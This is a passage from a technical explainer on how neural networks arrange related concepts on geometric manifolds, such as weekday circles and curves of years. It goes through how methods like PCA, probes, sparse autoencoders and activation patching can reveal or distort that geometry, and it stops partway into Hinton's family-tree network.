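# Learned manifolds of relations in neural networks and what their geometry explains

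## What it means for a network to hold relations on a manifold

A neural network computes its output from its input in a sequence of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. Just as three numbers fix a point in a room, the thousands of numbers in a large language model's activation fix a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. The space of all possible activations at a layer is called the layer's activation space.

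Researchers often find that a trained network's activations for related inputs lie on a regular shape. The days of the week lie in order around a loop, and the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve. Mathematicians call curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts manifolds, and a representation manifold is one formed by the activations for the values of a single concept. It can hold relations between inputs, such as Tuesday following Monday, in a form that people can measure and that later layers might compute with. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) note that many such shapes have been documented but judge that the field has barely begun to understand their causal role.

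Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The stream has no preferred axes, because the model behaves the same if the stream is rotated and every weight matrix that touches it is rotated to compensate. A single coordinate therefore means little by itself, but the rotation preserves how points are arranged relative to one another.

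### Dimension and distance on a manifold

A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up. A position on a thin wire can be given by one number, however the wire bends, so the wire has an intrinsic dimension of one. The extrinsic dimension is the number of directions the shape spans in the surrounding space, which is two for a circle and three for a coiled spring. When a manifold bends, the straight-line distance between two points can be shorter than the geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest path that stays on the manifold.

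Suppose that a network placed the seven weekdays at equal intervals round a circle of radius one. The distances would be these:

| Days apart | Straight line | Along the arc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 2.69 |

The table is complete because days four apart in one direction are three apart in the other. From the first row to the last, the elapsed time and the arc length both triple, but the straight-line distance grows by a factor of only 2.25. Judging by straight-line distance would therefore make Monday and Thursday seem closer in time than they are.

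The straight line between two days also leaves the circle. Its midpoint is 0.10 from the nearest point of the circle for neighbouring days, but 0.78 for Monday and Thursday, which puts it in the near-empty middle where no day lies. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general result that, on a manifold of bounded curvature, the gap between the straight path and the path along the manifold shrinks with the square of the separation for nearby points, but this is not guaranteed for distant ones.

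### Four ways for geometry to carry a relation

The loosest relation a manifold can hold is nearness. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) starts from a picture in which two images of cats map to nearby points, and a cat and a car map to distant ones. Nearness shows that two things are alike but not in what respect. Order along a curve is more specific, since it gives each year a predecessor and a successor and puts 1950 between 1940 and 1960. A relation can also be a constant displacement, which is the same arrow wherever it starts, as in the famous word arithmetic "king − man + woman = queen" that Chris Olah takes as his starting point in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Or it can be a transformation that moves every point by one rule. On the weekday circle, a rotation of about 51.4 degrees takes each day to the next, and three such rotations give the day three days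 later.

Adding a fixed nonzero vector cannot represent the step from one weekday to the next. Seven days after Monday is Monday again, but adding the vector seven times never returns to the starting point. A cyclic relation like this needs a loop and something like a rotation to move around it.

Nearness is also the most easily altered of these relations under a change of coordinates. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that cosine similarity, the usual measure of the angle between two activations, generally changes when a linear map stretches the space, although the information in the activations stays the same. In a simplified network without normalisation steps, one could stretch an activation space, undo the stretch in the weights that read from it, and get identical outputs with different distances between activations. Order along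 a curve would stay the same, and a constant displacement would still be constant. The rotation would become some other linear map that still returns each day to its place after seven applications.

### Manifolds in the data and manifolds in the network

The manifold hypothesis, an older idea about data, holds that many real data sets lie close to shapes of low intrinsic dimension, even when each item consists of many numbers. For example, a photograph of a cup on a turntable has millions of pixel values, but the turntable's angle determines them all. The photographs therefore lie on a loop in the space of images before any network processes them.

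A network can have a manifold in its activations without having learned it, and the evidence for learning differs between images and text. Given the cup photographs, a network with random weights will usually produce a loop of activations too, because a network without sudden jumps maps a continuous loop of inputs to a continuous path. The loop is therefore not evidence of training. Language models, however, receive tokens as arbitrary entries in a vocabulary list, in which "Monday" is no closer to "Tuesday" than to "Thursday", so a weekday circle has to come from what the model learned. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces such shapes to regularities in how often words occur together.

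### Many concepts in one activation

An activation for the word "Tuesday" encodes the weekday, the language of the sentence, the topic and much else. The linear representation hypothesis is the standard account of how these fit into one vector. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) separates the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that each concept has a single direction in activation space. The second is that the activation is a sum of the directions for the few concepts present, each scaled by its strength. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and few concepts occur at once, a network can hold more concepts than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition.

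A loop does not fit on one direction. Engels and colleagues therefore keep the sum and give up the single direction, letting a concept occupy a small subspace. In a slightly relaxed version of their hypothesis, the activation for an input $x$ is

$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f} \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x),$$

where $\rho_f(x)$ is how strongly concept $f$ is present and $v_f(x)$ is a vector of length one inside that concept's subspace. If $v_f$ never changes, this is the old hypothesis again. If it moves as the input changes from Monday to Tuesday, the path it traces is the representation manifold. Olah regards the additive part as much the deeper of the two claims: most interpretability methods could adapt to multidimensional concepts with little change, but a failure of addition would mean starting again.

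Any two numbers make a two-dimensional vector, so Engels and colleagues need a test for when two dimensions form one concept. They call a pair reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, as might be possible with the latitude and longitude of places, or into parts that never occur together, as with breeds of dog. A circle cannot be split either way, because each coordinate constrains the other (a point at the far right must be at mid-height) and both are nonzero at most points. Olah proposes looking for continuity instead. If "midnight on Tuesday" lands between Tuesday and Wednesday, the circle is more than seven separate directions arranged in a ring. Engels and colleagues report that the circles they found reflect a continuous notion of time.

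Additivity can also fail when a network represents two quantities jointly. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines activations that encode the mean and spread of a predicted distribution over numbers, and finds that adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the spread does not reproduce the sheet that the two form together. On the multidimensional version, mean and spread would therefore have to count as one two-dimensional concept.

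Linear reading may also explain why manifolds bend more than they seem to need to. If a model represented years along a straight line, a linear projection could extract only a quantity that rises or falls steadily with the year. Detecting whether a song dates from the 1960s requires a number that is high in that decade and low before and after it. A linear projection can produce that number only if the curve bends in another direction. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) found roughly this in Meta's language model Llama 2-7b, where linear projections of the curve of release years approximately separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s.

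### When a concept and its manifold have the same shape

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) makes the so far informal idea of "shape" exact. It defines a feature, its word for a concept, as a metric space, which is a set of possible values with a distance between every two of them. For years, the distance might be the number of years between them; for hues, the shorter way round the colour wheel; for a taxonomy, the number of steps through the tree. The paper also assumes that the set is compact, which roughly means that it has no missing endpoints and does not extend to infinity.

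Under their continuous correspondence hypothesis, a continuous, one-to-one map $\phi$ takes each value of the concept to a direction in activation space that depends on that value alone. The concept and its manifold then have the same topology, because a continuous one-to-one map from a compact space to activation space has a continuous inverse on its image. An interval becomes a curve, a circle becomes a loop, and holes and branching points carry over.

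Each assumption does some work:

- Without one-to-one, two values could share a point, and no later layer could tell them apart from this part of the activation.
- Without continuity, neighbouring years could land far apart and the curve could break into pieces.
- Without compactness the inverse can fail. An interval that lacks one endpoint wraps continuously and one-to-one onto a full circle, yet an interval and a circle have different topologies.
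- If the direction depended on the rest of the sentence as well, Tuesday would have a different place in every context and there would be no single manifold to describe.

The result is weak for weekdays, because any seven distinct points have the same topology as seven separate values. The claim that weekdays lie on a circle is therefore about the distances between them, or about the times between one day and the next.

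Distances need another assumption. Modell and colleagues suppose that for nearby values $z$ and $z'$, the cosine similarity of their representations is a smooth function $g$ of the squared distance between the values, and that it falls as the distance grows:

$$\mathrm{CosSim}(\phi(z), \phi(z')) = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big), \qquad g'(0) < 0.$$

From this they prove that the length of any path on the manifold equals the length of the corresponding path through the concept, times the constant $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$, so the manifold and the concept are isometric up to a scale factor. For vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. Over a tiny step of size $d$, the similarity is about $1 + g'(0)d^2$, so the step on the manifold is about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ long. Adding up the tiny steps along a path gives the result. For a clock hand that moves steadily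 round the weekday circle, the similarity at a distance of $d$ days is $\cos(2\pi d/7)$ and the constant is $2\pi/7$, which is the 0.90 per day in the table.

The theorem requires agreement only at short range, but with the same $g$ everywhere. If similarity drops faster along one stretch of the concept than another, the manifold is longer there and its length is no longer proportional to distance along the concept, although the topology stays intact. If similarity fell in proportion to distance rather than its square, the tiny steps that make up a path would shrink too slowly and their sum would grow without limit.

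Modell and colleagues tested the account on three concepts. For colour names and calendar dates, they used text embeddings (vectors that summarise a whole text) from an OpenAI model. For the years 1900 to 1999, they used the part of GPT-2 small's activations that concerns years, isolated with a sparse autoencoder, which decomposes activations into many learned directions. They estimated distance along each manifold by measuring paths that step between nearest neighbours.

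The years lay along the curve in almost perfect calendar order, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99. But recent years lay further apart than early ones. Modell and colleagues then replaced the plain count of years with a logarithmic scale, $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On that scale the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times the step from 1900 to 1901, and the correlation between distances on the curve and distances on the scale rose to 0.99. Dates fitted a plain circular year with a correlation of 0.97, but colours fitted the hue circle only weakly.

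The topological claim is solid for the years. The metric claim is easier to doubt, because the logarithmic scale was tried only after the plain one had failed on the same data, so the 0.99 measures fit and doesn't confirm a prediction. For colours and dates, the match also appeared only after all but the first few principal components (the directions of greatest variation) were discarded, and the discarded components reportedly often showed clear structure too. Olah had warned that what looks like noise around a clean picture may be essential to the correct distances. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) makes the choice of metric less ad hoc by comparing several candidate shapes for one concept.

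Cosine similarity does not always track relatedness. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compared different ways of representing the same sentence in BERT-family models. In RoBERTa, these representations were close together but performed very differently on linguistic tasks.

### Recoverable, matching, used, explanatory

Claims about latent geometry come in four kinds, from weakest to strongest. A relation is recoverable if it can be decoded from the activations, typically with a linear probe (a linear model trained to predict a property of the input). It is matching if the geometry of the activations has the relation's structure. It is used if the model's output depends on that geometry, and explanatory if the geometry and the operations on it together account for the behaviour.

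A probe can recover a relation from a network's representations even when their geometry does not match that relation. If the seven weekdays are represented by perpendicular unit vectors, a probe will identify the day every time and, given the calendar as training labels, will also name the next day. But every pair of days is 1.41 apart, so Tuesday is no closer to Monday than Friday is, and the probe gets the order of the week from its labels.

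A network's activations can match the structure of a set of relations without the network using that structure. Engels and colleagues cite a study by Hanna and colleagues in which a language model's activations for the numbers from 0 to 100 formed a U-shaped curve that turned out not to be causal. To test whether a network uses such a structure, researchers intervene by changing the activations during the computation and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Wurgaft and colleagues first measure how well distances among activations agree with distances among outputs, then intervene, because agreement alone is correlational.

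In Modell's experiment on Llama 2-7b, linear probes could read a work's release year from layers where intervening on the activation no longer affected the model's answer. For 1,400 songs, films and books, he added a vector from the fitted curve to the activation at the end of the title and recorded whether the model then gave a release year within two years of the target. This sometimes worked, most often at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, but had no effect from layer 20 on. Linear probes could still read the release year in those later layers about as well as they could halfway through the model's 32 layers. The model had probably already copied what it needed to later tokens. Each added vector was a hundred times its fitted length, which pushes the activation far beyond the curve. The successful interventions therefore show that these directions can change the answer,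 but they are weaker evidence that the model ordinarily moves along the curve to reach it.

Even an intervention that cleanly steers a release year does not show which later components use the curve or what they compute from it. For example, researchers have found that small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, represent numbers on circles but can use two different algorithms, the "clock" and the "pizza", to compute the right sum from them.

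## How latent geometry is measured and drawn, and where each method misleads

Nobody can see a space of several thousand dimensions, so every published circle or curve comes from a calculation that reduces the activations to two or three coordinates, or to a single score. Each calculation keeps some relations between the points and discards others, and some will produce a smooth curve from little more than noise. Researchers usually plot the activations first, then decode information from them, and finally intervene on them.

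### From activations to a first picture

To draw the days of the week, a researcher runs the model on many prompts that mention different days, records the activation at one layer and one token, and averages the activations that share a day. The average for day $c$, over its $n_c$ prompts, is that day's centroid:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c} x_i .$$

Averaging cancels whatever else the prompts encode, provided it is uncorrelated with the day. If the Sunday prompts mention church more often than the others do, Sunday's centroid shifts towards that topic. Averaging also hides spread, so seven centroids can form a ring even when the individual activations for neighbouring days overlap. The average of points on a curve also falls inside the curve. If the activations for Tuesday evenly cover a seventh of a circle, their centroid sits at 97% of the radius, but if they evenly cover half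 the circle, it sits at 64%.

Principal component analysis (PCA) then turns the centroids, or the raw activations, into a picture. It subtracts the overall mean and finds the direction along which the points vary most, which is the first component. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Projecting onto the first two components gives the flat picture that retains the most variance. Projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two points are at least as far apart in activation space as they are in the plot, and may be distant even if they coincide there.

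PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, so it misses a concept whose subspace is not aligned with them, as *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* points out. Data sets with different shapes can also have the same principal components. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, show this for three data sets in two dimensions: a single bell-shaped cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

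### An arc with no mechanism behind it

PCA can also produce a curve that looks like a discovery. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the cleanest case. Their random walk starts at the origin, and at each of $n$ steps it adds a fresh random vector:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t .$$

When the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the random steps are almost perpendicular to each other. If each step has length one, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between the positions at times $s$ and $t$ is about $|t-s|$. The path's only structure is therefore that positions close in time are close in space. It turns through nearly a right angle at every step and never returns to an earlier position.

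PCA nevertheless finds waves in it. The direction of greatest variance has to separate early positions from late ones, which gives a slow half-wave. The next component must be perpendicular to that, and the slowest such pattern is a full wave, with both ends of the walk on one side and the middle on the other. For a long walk, the position along component $k$ at time $t$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \lambda_k \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2},$$

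and the component's share of the total variance is $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$.

| Component | Waves across the sequence | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 61% |
| 2 | 1 | 15% |
| 3 | 1½ | 7% |
| 4 | 2 | 4% |

Up to a common scale, the first coordinate is $c = \cos(\pi t/n)$ and the second is $\tfrac12\cos(2\pi t/n) = c^2 - \tfrac12$. Plotting the first two components therefore gives exactly a parabola, with the start and end of the walk at its tips and the middle at its turning point. These two components hold 76% of the variance. Plots of higher components form looping, self-crossing Lissajous curves, and the first three components together trace a twisting path in three dimensions.

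Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match. Their proof covers steps from any distribution with zero mean and a finite covariance matrix, if the matrix's rank is much larger than the number of steps. They then tracked the parameters of an image classifier, ResNet-50-v2, during training. In the middle of training, the parameters' path looked almost identical to a random walk, apart from extra variance on the first component and a slight outward turn at the tips of the parabola. The effect needs correlation that lasts. When a pull towards the origin removed a tenth of the walk's displacement at each step, the curves became unrecognisable over 1,000 steps.

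Maxwell Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, showed that the problem reaches well beyond random walks. Signals that are smooth in time or space give oscillating components, and so do copies of one brief signal with slightly different timing. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the second route. Suppose that every neuron $i$ produces the same bump $z(t)$, scaled by $a_i$ and shifted by a small time $\tau_i$. Then

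$$y_i(t) = a_i\, z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\, z(t) + a_i \tau_i\, z'(t),$$

so PCA finds a second component shaped like the bump's slope, which goes up and then down. There was only ever one signal.

The years of the twentieth century meet the conditions for the artefact because neighbouring years are represented similarly and distant ones are not. A U-shaped curve of years is therefore good evidence of order and of similarity between neighbours, which are both real, but not of a circular code or a periodic operation. Researchers can distinguish weekdays from this case by checking whether the ends of the sequence meet. The first and last years lie far apart at the tips of the U, whereas Sunday lies next to Monday on a weekday circle. An open sequence whose similarity simply fades with separation would not close up like that.

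*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) applied a finer test to a network trained on properties of atomic nuclei. In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and lower-frequency components explain more variance. The network's first two components for the number of protons instead showed a split between even and odd numbers. This alternation has the highest frequency possible for a sequence of whole numbers, so it would explain the least variance if it came from smoothness alone.

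### Pictures built from distances

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts from a table of distances instead of a list of activations. The classical version puts the squared distances in a matrix $D^{(2)}$, forms

$$B = -\tfrac12\, J D^{(2)} J, \qquad J = I - \tfrac1n \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

and draws the points from the leading eigenvectors of $B$, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. With straight-line distances the result is the same as PCA's, parabola included. MDS earns its place when the distances come from elsewhere, such as differences between a model's outputs or lengths along a curve.

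The characteristic error of MDS arises when no arrangement of points in flat space has the required distances. For example, suppose four points are spaced around a circle, one unit apart along the arc, so that opposite points are two units apart. In flat space, the second and fourth points would both have to lie halfway between the first and third, which would put them in the same place instead of two units apart. MDS draws a square with the correct diagonals but sides of 1.41 instead of 1. The only sign of the error is a negative eigenvalue, which the plot doesn't show.

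Supervised MDS, the method in the 2026 work on hypothesis-driven manifold analysis, turns the procedure round. A researcher first states a candidate shape as a distance $d(y_i, y_j)$ between labels. For dates expressed as fractions of a year, a circle corresponds to

$$d(y_i,y_j) = 2\sin\big(\pi \min(\delta,\, 1-\delta)\big), \qquad \delta = |y_i - y_j| .$$

The method then finds the linear projection $W$ that minimises

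$$\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert W(x_i - x_j)\rVert^2 - d(y_i,y_j)^2\big)^2 ,$$

and scores the fit on held-out activations by the stress, which is the summed squared error in distance divided by the summed squared target distance. The experiments compared seven candidates, among them lines, logarithmic lines, semicircles, circles and clusters. At the last token of the prompt, dates fitted a circle best when the question was who came first, and clusters when the question was who was born in a given season. Events from 1900 to 2000 fitted a semicircle.

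The ranking covers only the shapes chosen for comparison, and the top-ranked shape may still fit poorly. In one three-billion-parameter Llama model, the circle ranked first for both dates and times of day, but it scored 2.50 for dates and only 1.28 for times of day (higher is better). Scores for different shapes were often so close that 500 rounds of resampling were needed to rank them. For durations and frequencies, a logarithmic line fit best, but the labels were also spaced logarithmically, so the apparent compression may come from the data set, as acknowledged in the paper. Randomised labels scored far worse than the real ones, which shows that the method cannot fit just anything. This control does not rule out the PCA artefact, because shuffling destroys the similarity between neighbours along with all other structure. A better control for the semicircle would be an artificial sequence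 with the same similarity between neighbours and no other structure.

Isomap applies MDS to distances along the manifold. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, takes the length of the shortest path through the links as the geodesic distance between two points, and runs MDS on these distances. Isomap can recover the single line that PCA misses in the dinosaur outline, if the outline is densely sampled. Modell and colleagues measured their curve of years using the same kind of path.

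The distances depend on the number of neighbours. If it is too small, the network of links splits into disconnected pieces, and if it is too large, a link can jump between two folds of the curve. Even one such shortcut alters many distances. Varying the number also tests smoothness, because path lengths on a well-sampled smooth curve barely change until shortcuts appear. On the random walk, however, a link that spans $m$ steps has length $\sqrt{m}$, so a route across $L$ steps has length $L/\sqrt{m}$, and quadrupling the number of neighbours halves every long distance. The parabola in the PCA plot therefore does not correspond to a curve of definite length.

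The two most popular drawing methods, t-SNE and UMAP, largely give up on long distances. t-SNE gives point $i$ a probability of choosing point $j$ as a neighbour,

$$p_{j|i} \propto \exp\!\big(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\big),$$

with the width $\sigma_i$ set separately for each point so that all have about the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges points on the page so that a similar set of probabilities, computed from the plot, matches these as closely as possible. The penalty for separating true neighbours is heavy, and the penalty for misplacing distant points is slight. Because the widths adapt, dense groups spread out and sparse ones contract. UMAP builds a weighted network of neighbours, again with local rescaling, and lays it out by pulling linked points together and pushing sampled unlinked points apart.

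Both methods are good at showing which points are neighbours. The sizes and densities of clusters and the gaps between them are mostly unreliable, and either method can split a continuous loop into separate clusters. So neither can support a claim that weekdays are evenly spaced or that years follow a logarithmic scale.

### What a probe can find

A linear probe produces an accuracy score instead of a picture. Researchers fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ predicts a label, such as the year a prompt mentions, from an activation $x$. They then measure the probe's accuracy on activations they didn't use to fit it.

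A linear probe can easily score well in thousands of dimensions. A linear map can place any seven points on a perfect circle, in any order, unless the points satisfy an exact linear relation. Finding a probe that maps seven weekday centroids onto a ring is therefore not evidence that the model represents the week as a circle, and testing the probe on new prompts about the same seven days adds little. A stronger test fits the probe on some values and tests it on others, such as even years and then odd ones.

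*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (John Hewitt and Percy Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. For a task such as labelling parts of speech, they built a control task in which each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can solve it only by memorising. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Popular probes on ELMo, a language model, were not selective. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers, because probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at labelling parts of speech but probes on the second were substantially more selective.

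A selective probe can still recover information the model does not use. Suppose a direction $v$ separates the weekdays, but every later weight matrix $W$ satisfies $Wv = 0$. The probe will recover the day from $v$, even though no change along $v$ can affect the output. Probe training does not use the later layers, so refining the probe cannot reveal this.

### Scores for comparing two networks

Two networks rarely have matching coordinates, or even the same number of them, so researchers compare how each arranges the same inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, computes a table of dissimilarities between inputs for each network, often one minus the correlation between activations, and then correlates the tables:

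$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(d_X(i,j),\, d_Y(i,j)\big).$$

With a rank correlation, the score depends only on which pairs are closer than which.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares inner products instead. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of the two networks, one row per input, with the mean of each column subtracted. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

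where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations and overall scale.

CKA gives most weight to the directions of greatest variance, so neither a high score nor a low one shows whether two networks compute the same thing. Suppose two networks each encode two uncorrelated quantities. The first quantity is the same in both networks and has nine times the variance of the second, while their second quantities are unrelated. CKA is then $81/82$, or 0.99, even though the networks share only one of their two quantities. Now suppose both networks encode the same two quantities, with equal variance in one network, while the other stretches the second quantity threefold and compensates in its next layer. CKA is then 0.78, even though the networks' outputs can be identical.

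### How sparse autoencoders cut up a curve

Centroids isolate only the concepts that a researcher thought to vary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for concepts without labels. It encodes an activation $x$ as a list of non-negative strengths $z$ and rebuilds it from a dictionary $D$ of learned directions:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW), \qquad \hat{x} = zD .$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training reduces the error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero.

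Since strengths cannot be negative, two directions can cover only a wedge of a plane. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart can cover a whole circle around the origin, with at most two active at once. An SAE could also learn one direction for each of the seven weekdays and reconstruct their centroids just as well. Training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, but does not specifically reward a single coherent description of the circle.

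Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a manifold. In compact capture, a small fixed group of features acts as a coordinate system for the whole manifold. In shattering, different features cover different parts with almost no overlap. In dilution, which lies between these, many features overlap and no small group accounts for the shape. They trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, and found that the outcome depended on how many features could be active at once. Compact capture peaked at around four active features, and larger numbers led to dilution.

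Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire found dilution in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five kinds of SAE on one layer and found that, averaged across manifolds and SAE designs, reconstruction kept improving well past the number of features the shape required. On the curve of years, most SAEs had some features that carried information about the decade and others that responded to the last digit, and so switched on every ten years. Goodfire's plain-language account, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives the example of a temperature curve, where a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end and a feature about extreme heat is active at the other. Someone who reads the labels one at a time will find two weather topics and miss the temperature scale that connects them.

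Putting the pieces back together is harder than it sounds. Features that tile neighbouring stretches of a curve need not point in similar directions, so grouping them by the angle between them, as Engels and colleagues did, can fail. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by when they are active, using a model from statistical physics:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

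Here $s_i$ is $+1$ if feature $i$ is active and $-1$ if not. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly features $i$ and $j$ activate together or exclude each other. Compact capture gives mostly positive values of $J_{ij}$, shattering gives strongly negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture. Grouping features by $J_{ij}$ separated colours, weekdays and temperatures where angles did not, though the comparison involved only three features from each. The same procedure found an unexpected manifold for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues treat the grouping as a workaround until there is a method that looks for manifolds directly.

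### What an intervention can disguise

Ablation, the bluntest intervention, deletes the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace or replaces it with an average. On a weekday circle, the average is the empty centre, so accuracy may drop because the new activation is unusual rather than because information about the day is gone. Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because backup components elsewhere in the model can take over its role.

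The supervised MDS experiments used a related method, adding random noise to the subspace that supervised MDS had found. Noise in two dimensions was enough to reduce accuracy on date questions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses those two dimensions, but it doesn't show whether the dates are arranged in a circle, because noise would damage any arrangement.

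Patching replaces an activation with one that the model produced for another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves the output of one component, and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component matters for recalling the location. To patch a single direction $v$ of length one, the researcher transfers only the part of the activation that lies along it:

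$$x_B' = x_B + \big(v\cdot x_A - v\cdot x_B\big)\,v .$$

Makelov and colleagues show how this can succeed on a direction that the model does not use. Let one direction differ between the two prompts but have no effect on later layers, and call it disconnected. Let another be able to change the answer but have the same value for both prompts, and call it dormant. Neither is any use alone: patching the disconnected direction changes nothing that later layers can detect, and patching the dormant one transfers no difference. Now patch along their diagonal,

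$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

If the prompts differ by 10 along the disconnected direction, the patch shifts the activation by 5 along each of the disconnected and dormant directions. The first shift does not affect later layers. The second gives the dormant direction a value that neither prompt produced, which changes the answer to Paris. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that $v$ is where the model stores the location. To check for this error, the researcher can remove the disconnected part of $v$ and patch again. The effect disappears because the prompts do not differ along the dormant direction, which is all that remains.

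Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object. The direction was in a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each token separately, and earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace so that patching it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Because the search optimises for that effect, it will select an illusory direction if patching that direction produces the effect. In the residual stream, the same search found a direction that held up under further tests. Makelov and colleagues expect illusory directions in any MLP layer between two components where one passes a feature to the other, though Wu and colleagues have since argued about how often such cases arise in practice.

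On a curved manifold, it is hard to intervene on activations without producing unnatural ones. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a circle of radius $r$ in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Combining the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is off the circle, at a distance of $1.41r$ from the centre. Patching enough pairs also produces points off the manifold for every shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured three methods in use: adding the mean difference between two groups, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. Manifold steering, which moves an activation along a fitted curve, is partly a response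 to this problem.

An intervention that moves activations outside their natural range can still give a valid result. If the displacement $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$ for the next weight matrix, then $W(x+v) = Wx$ and nothing downstream changes. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless. It becomes pernicious when it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use, which may produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason or alter behaviour on untested inputs. A displacement that is harmless to a claim about the final output can still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer. To reduce divergence, they add a training term that pulls intervened activations towards natural ones. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without making the intervention less accurate.

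Reducing all divergence does not show which part of it mattered. Distance from the natural activations is a poor guide to harm, because a large displacement may lie entirely in directions that later layers ignore, while a small one may activate a normally unused pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that harmful and harmless divergence are hard to separate in a real network because there is no ground truth about which interventions succeeded for the right reason.

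## Family trees and word analogies

Researchers were looking for relations in learned activations long before language models. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each. The trees had the same structure, so each English person had an Italian counterpart. Each fact consisted of a person, a relation and the answer. For example, Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer. There were 104 such facts, covering twelve relations, including father and niece.

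The input had one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each relation, so it carried no information about which people were alike. The person units fed a group of six units, and the relation units fed a separate group of six. Both groups fed a layer of twelve units. That layer fed another layer of six, which fed 24 output units, one per person. Only one person unit was on at a time, so the six weights leaving it determined how the first group of six responded to that person. A diagram of those weights shows how the network represents each person.

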